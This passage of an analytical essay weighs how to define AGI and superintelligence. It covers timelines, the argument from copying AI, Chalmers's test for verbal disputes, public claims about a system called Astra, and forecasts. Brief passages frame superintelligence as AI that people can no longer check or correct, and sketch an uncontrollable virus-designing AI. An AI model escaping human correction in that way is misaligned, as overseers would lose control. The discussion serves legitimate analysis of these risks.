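If an AGI needs at least 100 in every ability, the first AGI arrives in year 10, when memory becomes the last ability to reach that score. By then the system is far past the ASI level in knowledge, mathematics and programming. In those three abilities it would beat an ASI that scored exactly 200 in everything, though it is not yet an ASI itself. The first ASI arrives halfway through year 23, when memory, again the last ability, reaches the ASI level.

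If we use the average of the five abilities instead, the first AGI arrives after 3.3 years and the first ASI after 9.7. So the system counts as a superintelligence by the average shortly before it counts as an AGI by the stricter standard.

The stricter standard has some justification. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that falls below the human median in even one of their ten faculties to struggle in at least some real situations.

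Real abilities don't grow this steadily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that particular abilities can jump unpredictably while overall performance rises smoothly. For example, models suddenly became much better at adding large numbers when users prompted them to work step by step. Suppose a new technique raises memory from 60 to 200 in year 5. Vision would then be the slowest ability, so AGI would arrive in year 6 and ASI in year 16.

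The example also combines progress in generality with progress in performance. Under the strict standard, the systems become more general until year 10, as one ability after another reaches human level. After that they only get better at what they can already do. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel grade generality separately. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes their scheme as having five levels. An agent at the fourth level can operate across most human cognitive domains, and one at the fifth can do every human cognitive task. A system could be at the fifth level and no better than an ordinary person at anything, so two scales describe it better than one.

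### The argument that an AGI would be an ASI on arrival

Developers can copy an AI program almost at once, and this has led some people to think that there would be hardly any gap between AGI and ASI:

1. The developer of an AGI could run a huge number of copies of it.
2. Each copy could work much faster than a person.
3. Enough fast workers of human level would outperform any organisation of human experts.
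4. Anything that outperforms every such organisation is an ASI.

The first premise is plausible for AI like today's. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* estimates that the hardware used to train such an AGI could run millions of copies at once. To see roughly why the number is so large, suppose a model processes 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) in 100 days of training. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating one, so the same machines could generate 45 trillion tokens in another 100 days, or about 5 million a second. If each copy generates 10 tokens a second, which is faster than people speak, the machines could run half a million copies.

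But the first AGI might need a lot of computation for each task. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of four each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion at first would cost about $244,000 after six years and just under $1,000 after ten. Copying the AGI would then eventually produce a large workforce, but not as soon as the first AGI arrived.

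People often support the second premise by noting that computer chips switch far faster than neurons fire. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* calls this a sloppy argument and recommends comparing total operations per second. (If each human brain performs 10^15 operations per second, humanity performs about 8 × 10^24.) That is a better measure of how much thinking AI can do, but it doesn't show how soon one copy can finish a long chain of reasoning. Ten thousand slow copies can do as many operations per second as one copy that runs 10,000 times as fast, but if a proof requires a chain of reasoning that would take a slow copy ten years, only the fast copy could finish it in nine hours.

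The third premise is the most doubtful. If an AGI is only as good as the median adult, a million copies are like a million ordinary people, and the median adult can't do original mathematics. The copies might still succeed by luck. If each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of 30,000 copies solved it. But copies tend to make the same mistakes, and if they all missed the same step, a million attempts would be no better than one. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much a group gains when its members are so alike.

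A defender of the argument can reply that the first AGI won't be median at everything. The system in our example scores 260 in mathematics when it first counts as an AGI, so a million copies of it would be much more formidable than a million median adults.

### Coordination and tasks that can't be divided

Groups of AI agents also lose some effort to coordination. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, giving each the same total computation. A team with a central coordinator did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. Every kind of team did 39–70% worse than a single agent on planning in a game, where each step depends on earlier ones. Adding agents also tended to reduce performance when a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the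 time.

These results are only partly relevant to the copying argument. Kim and colleagues divided a fixed budget among the agents, so each member of a team had less computation than an agent working alone. A developer who makes more copies would normally give each one its own full budget. But some of the loss came from agents having to compress what they knew into messages, and extra computation wouldn't necessarily prevent that.

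Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, gave programming tasks to groups of one to 32 agents. Token use per agent fell as groups grew to about eight agents and then rose, which they attribute to coordination overhead. The number of pairs that might need to communicate grows from 28 with eight agents to 499,500 with a thousand.

The total number of tokens kept rising as agents joined, so the smallest groups used the fewest tokens to do the same task. A low average per agent may only mean that each agent did less, so it doesn't show that eight is the best size for a team. The study supports the general point that more agents take more compute to run, but it doesn't establish a particular limit on the number of useful copies.

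AI organisations would also have advantages that human ones lack. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AGI running a company could in effect talk to every employee, so the company would need fewer layers of management. We don't know how well this would work with a million agents, since we can't infer it from studies of 32.

Even perfect coordination doesn't help with steps that have to follow one another. Suppose a tenth of the time needed to develop a new material is spent waiting for one experiment to finish before designing the next. If a million copies of an AI did everything else instantly, the project would still take a tenth as long as before, so adding more copies could never make it more than ten times as fast.

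Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to outperform tens of thousands of experts on virtually all tasks, in perhaps a tenth of the time. Copies of an AGI might meet this standard on work that divides easily, such as searching for mistakes in millions of programs, and fail it elsewhere. So by their definition, an AGI wouldn't necessarily be an ASI as soon as it was built. But they think large enough groups of human-level AGIs would probably have superhuman abilities, at least in a quantitative sense. ASI could therefore follow AGI fairly soon.

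### Thresholds of consequence

Some people who write about the dangers of AI use "AGI" and "superintelligence" for thresholds defined by AI's consequences. AI reaches AGI when civilisation could keep developing, and keep building better AI, without any human contribution. It reaches superintelligence when people can no longer check its power, so they can correct a mistake only if the AI cooperates.

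A small difference in ability can make a large difference of this kind. If each neutron in a nuclear reactor produces an average of 0.99 neutrons in the next generation, a million neutrons will dwindle to about 43 after a thousand generations. If the average is 1.01, they will grow to about 21 billion. Similarly, the last percentage point of automation in AI development could matter more than the previous ten, because AI that does 99% of the work of developing its successor still has to wait for people to do the rest.

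These thresholds aren't regions on a scale of intelligence, though, because they also depend on an AI's circumstances. Whether people can restrain an AI depends on how many copies are running, what machines those copies control and how good human defences are. The same program could be past the second threshold in a country with poor computer security and short of it in one with excellent security.

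AI could also cross the thresholds in the opposite order to the one their names suggest. An AI that was brilliant at designing viruses might be impossible to stop long before any AI could run farms, power stations and chip factories. It would then have passed the threshold for superintelligence but not the one for AGI. That is an odd way to use the words, but both thresholds are clearly important, whatever we call them.

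### The view that general intelligence is a distinct algorithm

On another view, general intelligence is a particular kind of algorithm, which a system either has or lacks. *Foom & Doom 1* describes an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that is far more powerful than current AI. Its main example is that current AI systems are nowhere near able to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. If people were like these systems, they could do only small parts of the job and would need other intelligent beings to do the rest.

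If this view is correct, high scores can be misleading. The formula x − x³/6 approximates the sine of x well near zero. When x is 0.5, it gives 0.4792 and the true value is 0.4794. When x is 5, it gives −15.8 and the true value is −0.96. Someone who tested the formula only on small numbers would mistake it for the sine function. An AI that had learned from human examples might similarly do well on tasks like those in its training and very badly on others.

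The company example shows that current systems lack something, but they might have several separate weaknesses, such as poor memory and unreliable planning, rather than one missing ability. Developers could fix such weaknesses one at a time. The success of OpenAI's Astra at unfamiliar games is also some evidence that present methods can cope with novelty, although a game is much simpler than a company. A better test would measure how quickly a system's performance declines as tasks become less like anything in its training.

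The view makes AGI different in kind from today's AI but not from superintelligence, which could use the same algorithm with more computing power and more experience. People who accept the view may expect superintelligence to follow AGI quickly, perhaps within two years, because the hard discovery would already have been made.

### The width of the human range

The time between AGI and superintelligence depends partly on how widely human abilities vary. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* points out that this variation affects how much time people would have between economically important AI and AI that could threaten human existence.

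Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *My Childhood Role Model* that the range of human intelligence is very narrow. The village idiot and Einstein, who seem to mark the two ends of the scale in everyday life, have brains with the same parts. Yudkowsky thinks the difference between them is tiny compared with the difference between either of them and a chimpanzee. On his diagram, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left-hand end of a line that continues far to the right. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006, he said Einstein should be way off on the right.

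The argument is about the design of brains, but similar designs can perform very differently. *The range of human intelligence*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives the example of runners. Their bodies have nearly identical designs, but the fastest can run a mile in about a quarter of the time that mediocre runners take. Similarly, removing one random part can ruin a machine, but that doesn't show that the machine was easy to build.

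Whether a gap in intelligence is narrow depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose one physicist scores 100 for intelligence and another scores 110, and each extra point doubles a physicist's output. The gap is small in points, but the second physicist produces 1,024 times as much, so the gap is enormous if intelligence is measured by output. We can avoid choosing between these scales by asking how long it takes to build machines that cross the gap.

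AI Impacts measured how long AI took to cross the human performance range in several tasks. The figures below for chess, Go and StarCraft come from *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) and its companion pages on Go and StarCraft (both 2020). Those for draughts and image recognition come from summaries that AI Impacts (2020) published in the same month.

| Task | Part of the human range | Time AI took to cross it |
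|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | More than 30 years |
| Draughts | Beginner to superhuman | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 21 years |
| Recognising images | Untrained to trained human | 3 years |

In most of these cases, AI moved slowly through the range of human ability, which counts against Yudkowsky's argument if we take it as a prediction about the speed of progress. He has since accepted that this took longer than he expected, but he can still hold that intelligence can go far beyond Einstein's.

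The games don't show that the next crossing of the human range will take decades. Suppose it requires a thousandfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). According to Genewein and colleagues, the computing power that a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades. At that rate, the increase would take about 17 years. But they estimate that effective compute now grows by a factor of about 10 a year, because spending is rising and algorithms are improving too, so the increase would take about three years. This fits the finding by Margondai and colleagues that in some fields AI has recently gone from well below expert level to expert level in a year or two.

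Crossing the human range would also be only part of the passage, if an ASI has to outperform whole organisations of experts.

### AI research by AI, and what could slow it

The move from AGI to superintelligence could be much faster if AI systems did the research that led to better AI systems. Suppose the first doubling of their ability takes a year. If each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, ten doublings take just under two years. If every doubling takes a year, ten doublings take ten years. If each doubling takes 20% longer than the last because research gets harder, ten doublings take about 26 years. Nobody yet knows which case is closest to the truth, and Genewein and colleagues say there is no precedent to test a forecast against.

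One reason to expect research to get harder is that the chip industry now needs about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s to keep improving chips at the same rate. But if AI could do the work of those researchers, tenfold annual growth in effective compute would supply 18 times as many in about 15 months, far less time than it takes to train human scientists.

Some steps would still have to wait for others, because a factory has to make each new chip and testing an idea may mean training a large model.

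Another possible obstacle is that AI trained on human writing might only recombine human concepts. Genewein and colleagues imagine a model whose training data stops before Newton, and think it very unlikely that it could reason its way to general relativity. If current systems are limited in the same way, they could become faster and more knowledgeable than people without making discoveries of that kind, for which they would need to learn more from experiments. This is a good reason for doubt, but it rests on what we would expect to happen rather than on anything observed.

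Measuring progress also becomes harder above human level. A developer can compare a weaker system's answers with an expert's, but once no expert can find the right answer, the developer can't easily tell whether a change improved the system. Mathematics is partly an exception, since a computer can check a formal proof that nobody could have found, but there is no such check for a foreign policy. People might also deliberately slow AI development, for example after an accident, though competition between countries would make this difficult.

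Estimates of the timing are correspondingly loose. *Foom & Doom 1* puts AGI at "probably 5–25 years" away. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers narrower achievements, and reports that current trends suggest research-level performance in specialised sciences within a few years. Genewein and colleagues think the possibility of passing AGI and reaching ASI in the next decade or two "cannot easily be dismissed". This cautious estimate concerns when ASI might arrive, not how long it would take to get there from AGI.

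With low confidence, they expect AI either to level off before AGI or to progress fairly smoothly from AGI to a weak form of ASI. They think it implausible that progress would stop exactly at human level, since several obstacles would all have to be insurmountable at that point. I find this persuasive, because human ability is just the level evolution happened to reach, and there is no obvious reason why it should be hard for machines to go slightly further.

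### When the distinction is useful

The distinction between AGI and ASI is most reliable when the systems being compared are far apart. If one system is slightly above human level at everything and another outperforms whole research fields at everything, the second ranks higher however we weight their abilities. For systems in between, a list of what each can do may be more informative than either label.

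The distinction is also useful only if people have enough time between the two stages to act differently in each. A government might plan to retrain workers once AGI arrived and to restrict further development before ASI did. It could do these in sequence if the transition took ten years, but it would have to prepare for both at once if the transition took two months.

Finally, the labels have to match the changes that matter for the plan. Suppose a developer wants AI to help work out how to control more powerful AI. In our five-ability example, say the AI becomes useful for this when its mathematics and programming both reach 150, and people can no longer check its programs once its programming passes 240. The developer then has from the middle of year 6 until the end of year 10 to use the AI for this work. If the developer waits for a system at human level in everything, it will start just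 as that period ends.

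## Whether the dispute is only about a word

A developer who knows how good an AI is at mathematics and programming may not need to decide whether it is an AGI. Some people go further and call the question empty, arguing that "AGI" means whatever the speaker hopes for, fears or wants to sell. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, says her favourite definition is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's joke that AGI is "the big AI thing; real AI; the special sauce".

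People on both sides have motives for their views. A company that sells AI, or the chips that run it, gains if customers believe that AGI has arrived. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), claimed that the language models of the time were already AGI and gave four reasons why others wouldn't admit it: doubts about the tests, loyalty to rival theories of AI, a belief that humans or living things are special, and worry about the economic effects.

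Having a motive to make a claim doesn't make the claim false. Suppose a car dealer calls 95% of reliable cars reliable, but also 90% of unreliable ones. If half the cars are reliable, the dealer's word raises the chance that a particular car is reliable from 50% to only about 51%. We should inspect the car rather than assume it is unreliable, but we can do that only because we know what a reliable car is. If "AGI" means something different to each speaker, we may not know what to inspect in a system that someone calls AGI.

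### Banning the word

David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), describes a way to test whether a dispute is only about a word. He begins with William James's example of a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "go round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it and then behind it. Once we separate these two meanings, no disagreement remains.

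Most disputes are harder to sort out, because people can't always say what they mean by a word. Chalmers's method doesn't require them to:

1. Ban the word.
2. Look for a sentence without it that the parties still disagree about, where this disagreement is part of the original one.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute is not wholly verbal. If there is none, it almost certainly is.

Roughly, one disagreement is part of another if reasonable people who settled the first, either way, would then settle the second. Suppose Anna says that Astra is an AGI and Ben says that it isn't. When they stop using the word, they find that Anna thinks Astra could do an accountant's job for a month without help, and Ben thinks it couldn't. If settling that would settle their argument, a month's trial would be more useful to them than a definition of "AGI". But if they agree about the accountant's job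 and about everything else Astra can do, their dispute is only about the word.

A dispute over the sentence "Astra is an AGI" can be verbal or factual, depending on who is arguing and what they already agree about. Many disputes are a mixture of the two. If the parties ban the word "AGI" and still disagree, the sentence they now disagree about may contain another doubtful word, such as "understands", which they can ban in turn.

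Chalmers allows one exception. If a language had only one moral word, "good", its speakers couldn't express a moral disagreement after banning that word, even if the disagreement was real. He thinks that in English this happens only with very basic concepts.

People can also seem to agree only because they use the same word for different things. If Anna and Ben both say that AGI has arrived, but she means a system that can discuss any subject and he means one that could run a company, they may have very different beliefs about what AI can do.

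### The claim in *Nature*

Chen, Belkin and colleagues answered yes in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026. The four work in philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science. They start from the common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but say we can still recognise clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

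Much of their argument consists of removing requirements that they think people wrongly add. This table combines those reported by Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego and by the philosophy site Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*:

| Not required | Reason |
|---|---|
| Perfection | Few people have perfect knowledge even of their own field |
| Mastery of everything | No individual can do every cognitive task |
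| A brain like ours | The human brain is only one possible design |
| Superintelligence | Ordinary people are generally intelligent without it |
| A body | Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely by text and synthetic speech |
| Autonomy | An oracle that speaks only when someone asks it a question could still be intelligent |
| Fast learning | A chess master who needed ten years plays as well as one who needed one |

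They then sort the evidence into three tiers. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They say leading models had reached the first two tiers and that we can't demand the third, because hardly any people reach it.

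For the first tier, Johnson cites a test from March 2025 in which judges had to choose between GPT-4.5 and a real person, and took the model for the human 73% of the time. A perfect imitation would have scored about 50%. The higher score means that the model fitted the judges' idea of a person better than real people did, which isn't the same as being more intelligent than they are.

### The critics of the *Nature* comment

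Some of the philosophers who replied on Daily Nous objected to Chen and colleagues' definition of general intelligence. Daniel Story points out that some human cognitive tasks involve controlling a body. He argues that a disembodied alien might be intelligent but couldn't do those tasks, so it wouldn't meet the definition. This is a fair criticism of the wording, but nobody disagrees about whether chatbots can do physical tasks. Chen and colleagues could fix the definition by leaving those tasks out, as Morris and colleagues do.

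Will Conner suggests that a generally intelligent system must form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively, and he thinks the remark about the oracle hardly answers this. If we stop using the word "intelligent", much of the dispute disappears, because Chen and colleagues agree that current models don't form independent goals. That may still leave the factual question of whether a system that never sets its own goals can manage a long and unfamiliar project as well as a person can.

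Elisa Freschi objects to the point about fast learning. A baby learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the language that a model needs, and she takes this as a sign that the baby recognises patterns while the model relies on sheer quantity of data. The two chess masters play equally well, but by Chollet's definition the one who learned faster would normally count as more intelligent. How quickly a model learns something new is a question of fact, whether or not we call that speed a measure of intelligence.

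Tim Maudlin's more basic objection is that good answers are only evidence of intelligence, and that the strength of the evidence depends on what else we know. In principle, a huge table listing a sensible reply to every possible message would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. A shopper can normally tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but should look more carefully after hearing that somebody has been making convincing imitations. So we can reasonably infer intelligence from a person's answers but not from the same answers given by a machine.

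Maudlin is right that behaviour and intelligence are different, but we can learn little about language models from the table. Even if every message were just 100 characters long, each a letter or a space, there would be about 10^143 possible messages, and the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. A model that answers new questions well must be doing something other than looking up replies. Maudlin accepts that the table is impossibly large but says that language models are proof that an unintelligent system can be much smaller. This assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

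Chen and colleagues also agree with Maudlin that the models work quite differently from brains. If we ban the word "intelligence", their disagreement may come down to whether the models understand what they write. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would reject any requirement about how a system works, because they think that if a test isn't good enough, we should improve it. That is sensible if we want to know what a system can do, but it doesn't help if "understanding" refers to something that no test of behaviour could reveal. The dispute may then be one of the rare ones Chalmers describes, in which we have no other words for stating the disagreement.

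The blog post *Turing cycles* objects to the question itself. It describes human-level intelligence as a mixed collection of abilities, so AI has it in one sense and lacks it in another. Kenny Easwaran, on Daily Nous, questions the assumption that even people have general intelligence. Chen and colleagues set aside the view that they don't as too disconnected from most discussion of AI. That description is odd, since LeCun had defended the view in public two months earlier.

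### The claims about Astra

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before Astra's launch in September 2026, Brockman agreed that the definition of AGI was still unsettled. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), he also said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." At the launch he welcomed people to "the AGI era".

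Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, announced on 6 September that AGI had arrived. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, notes that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more coming. Huang had made the same announcement in March, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. In March he pointed to the popularity of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) and said an AI could run a $1 billion company, though not Nvidia. On a call with investors in August, he called the milestone senseless and said AGI had already arrived for certain tasks.

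An AGI for certain tasks sounds a lot like narrow AI. If the milestone was senseless in August, it is unclear what reaching it in September could mean. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* suggests that Huang was trying to sell chips. Whether or not he was, his announcement is about as informative as the car dealer's description, so we have to look at Astra itself.

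The AGI Society, a group of researchers in the field, observed on 10 September that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, so their agreement may be only verbal. It then assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed over several decades, but noted that the field has no generally accepted test.

The results are mixed. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on very hard mathematics problems (FrontierMath Tier 4), 72.6% on a test of using a computer (OSWorld 2.0) and 41.4% on AutomationBench. For Turing's imitation game, the society could cite evidence only from earlier GPT models. Other proposals, such as the coffee test, which involves making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, need a robot as well as a language model.

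OpenAI had also just announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations. But a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. If one system proves theorems and another uses a computer well, it doesn't follow that either can do both. Crediting one machine with both achievements would make it a composite, like the expert who is a surgeon, a judge and a translator.

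The society includes a test by Gary Marcus, a critic of current AI, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage. They listed ten quite different tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Anyone who accepts the test can argue only about which of the tasks Astra can do. The number eight is somewhat arbitrary, but they chose it before anyone knew how Astra would perform.

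We can apply Chalmers's method to Astra by replacing the claim that it is an AGI with more specific ones:

| Claim about Astra | Whether people disagree |
|---|---|
| It learned most ARC-AGI-3 levels in fewer moves than the median tester | Hardly, because ARC Prize measured this |
| It can pass for a person in conversation | Probably not much, although the evidence comes from earlier models |
| It could do most paid work without supervision | Yes, and trials at work could settle it |
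| It can have original ideas | Yes, but they first need to agree on what counts as original |
| Its abilities are broad enough for the name "AGI" | Yes, but only verbally if they agree on everything else |

Goertzel's doubts belong in the fourth row. He told Musser that Astra had only done things for him that he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to read the whole internet. OpenAI could agree with Bach about how much Astra has read and still call it an AGI, because the company's charter doesn't mention efficient learning. So that disagreement is largely about what "AGI" means, unlike the one about paid work.

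### A contract that depended on the word

A verbal dispute can still matter. Chalmers mentions the Monty Python sketch in which a man pays for an argument and complains that he is getting only contradiction. The two men may disagree only about the word "argument", but its meaning determines whether the customer got what he paid for.

OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract of this sort. According to Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), Microsoft could have lost some of its rights to OpenAI's models and products if OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI. OpenAI therefore had a reason to prefer a definition that was easy to meet, and Microsoft had a reason to prefer a harder one. Suppose ending those rights would have been worth $10 billion a year to OpenAI. If AI met the easier definition in 2028 and the harder one in 2032, the choice of definition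 would have been worth $40 billion to OpenAI, even if the companies agreed on every fact about the technology.

The companies weakened the clause and then removed it:

| Period | What a declaration of AGI would have changed |
|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | Microsoft would have lost its privileged access to OpenAI's technology |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | Microsoft would have kept important rights until 2032, and an independent panel would have had to confirm the declaration |
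| Since April 2026 | Nothing |

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the latest terms give Microsoft a licence until 2032, however far the technology advances. The licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through other companies' data centres. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, and Microsoft no longer shares its revenue with OpenAI.

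The panel might have made disputes fairer, but its members would still have needed a definition. The 2032 date avoids the problem because it can be applied without defining intelligence. It also meant that Microsoft's rights were no longer at risk when OpenAI's president said in September that he thought AGI was here.

### Forecasts for different definitions

Forecasts also depend on what people mean by the word. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus predict when AI will meet two published sets of conditions. "Weakly general" AI has to pass several tests, including a conversation test, school mathematics and an old video game. The "first general" AI must pass harder tests and also assemble a model car. The table compares the site's forecasts from July 2026, before Astra's release, with those in a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues.

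| What people were predicting | Middle estimate |
|---|---|
| Metaculus: "weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus: "first general" AI | October 2032 |
| Survey: machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| Survey: full automation of labour | 2116 |

The four-year gap on Metaculus makes sense because handling small parts is hard for robots. The 69-year gap in the survey is much stranger. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. But for both questions, the survey told people to consider what was feasible, not what employers would adopt. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every job. The dates should therefore have been close together.

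The gap seems to come more from the wording than from a real difference between the two milestones. Perhaps "all tasks" makes people think of tests and calculations, while "all occupations" makes them think of nurses and plumbers. According to the same report, asking about a single definition in different ways can move estimates by 10 to 15 years, so a clear definition doesn't guarantee consistent forecasts.

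Separating the verbal part of a disagreement from the rest does help. Suppose Anna predicts AGI in 2028 and Ben predicts it in 2040, but she means the weak kind and he means the strong kind. When each forecasts both, Anna gives 2028 and 2034, and Ben gives 2031 and 2040. Their first predictions were twelve years apart, but they disagree by only three years about the weak kind and six about the strong kind. These remaining disagreements are about the future of AI rather than the meaning of the word. The forecasting report likewise finds that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they use the same definition.

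### Toner's case for dropping "AGI"

In 2026 Toner argued that people should stop using the term "AGI", which she compared to a cloud of related ideas. While AI was far from all of them, people could use the term to point in a general direction, and the differences between the ideas hardly mattered. They might never have mattered if AI had progressed evenly, because it would have met all the definitions at about the same time. But AI's abilities are uneven, and today's systems meet some definitions while falling well short of others.

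She thinks the word now does harm. One person may use "AGI" for a chatbot with tools, another for AI that could run civilisation without people, and a third for a conscious machine that works like a brain. They can discuss how to prepare for AGI without noticing that they are preparing for different things.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has in effect answered her by arguing that a place can be a clear destination from far away and a vague one close up. A passenger who asks the way to London after landing there will get a puzzled look, but London was still a real destination.

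This is a good defence of past use of the word, and Toner mostly agrees with it, but it is weaker as a defence of using the word now. Someone in one part of London can reach any other part within an hour or two, whereas the definitions of AGI may be met many years apart. In that respect AGI is more like Europe. A traveller who has landed in Lisbon has reached Europe but may still be far from a meeting in Helsinki.

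Toner would keep "superintelligence" for AI that is far smarter than people in most or all ways. She admits that this term also covers a range of meanings, but thinks AI is still far enough from all of them for the word to be useful. That seems right for the more demanding definitions, since no current system outperforms whole research fields at nearly everything.

But a word can stop being useful even if the technology doesn't change. One reader replied to Toner that misleading definitions of superintelligence were already appearing, and the US government has since adopted "Super Intelligence" as a name that covers spam filters. Her advice is also temporary by her own reasoning, because when AI gets close enough to superintelligence to meet some definitions and not others, people will need to drop that word as well, or at least say which definition they are using.

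### Whether the substitutes are any clearer

Toner thinks people mainly use "AGI" to say that AI still has a long way to go, or that everything will change once it reaches some point. For the first purpose, she suggests talking about superintelligence or about AI far more capable than today's. For the second, she recommends naming the point. Her examples are AI that fully automates AI research, AI as adaptable as people, AI that can sustain itself without people, and AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration.

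These are clearly different, so naming one removes much of the ambiguity, but not the vagueness. Suppose an AI company's research consists of 90 short tasks that take people 4 hours each and 10 long ones that take 54 hours each. An AI that does all the short tasks has automated 90% of the tasks but only 40% of the hours. The forecasting report suggests that planners reconsider their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. This company would have passed that mark if planners count tasks, but not if they count hours.

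"Fully automated" avoids that problem, because 100% of the tasks is also 100% of the hours. But people would still have to decide whether choosing the company's goals, approving its budget and checking that the AI is safe count as part of the research.

"As adaptable as people" leaves open the old question of which people, as does Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. "Consciousness" is a worse term because it is at least as disputed as "AGI", and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig say that nobody knows how to measure consciousness. It is still useful to mention consciousness separately, because worrying that an AI might suffer is different from worrying about losing a job, and people with either concern should not have to argue about AGI to express it.

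Other substitutes use numbers. Mustafa Suleyman, a cofounder of DeepMind, proposed "Artificial Capable Intelligence", which an AI would demonstrate by quickly turning $100,000 into a million dollars online. This test is precise, but a program can pass it by luck. A program that staked all the money on a fair bet with a tenfold return would pass 10% of the time. If ten developers each tried this once, there would be a 65% chance that at least one would pass. Repeating the test would make luck less important, but a narrow program that was brilliant at trading shares could still pass.

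Toner also suggests vivid milestones, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year. The approach comes partly from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who complains that phrases like "virtually all cognitive tasks" make people's eyes glaze over. Tenfold growth would be obvious and hard to dispute, but it would come far too late to warn governments that they need to make plans. People now use about 20 terawatts of power, so after four years of such growth they would be using more than all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

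Self-sufficient AI is probably the clearest of Toner's milestones, and it matters because such an AI would no longer need people. It corresponds closely to the threshold at which civilisation could continue without human help, but we still have to specify for how long. Suppose people vanished, and a data centre with its own solar panels lost a tenth of its chips each year. It would still have about a third of them after ten years, but fewer than three in 100,000 after a century. The AI might be self-sufficient for a decade, but not permanently unless it could also make chips. We can choose ten years or a hundred, and people who accept the choice can then argue about robots, mines and chip factories instead of what "general" means.
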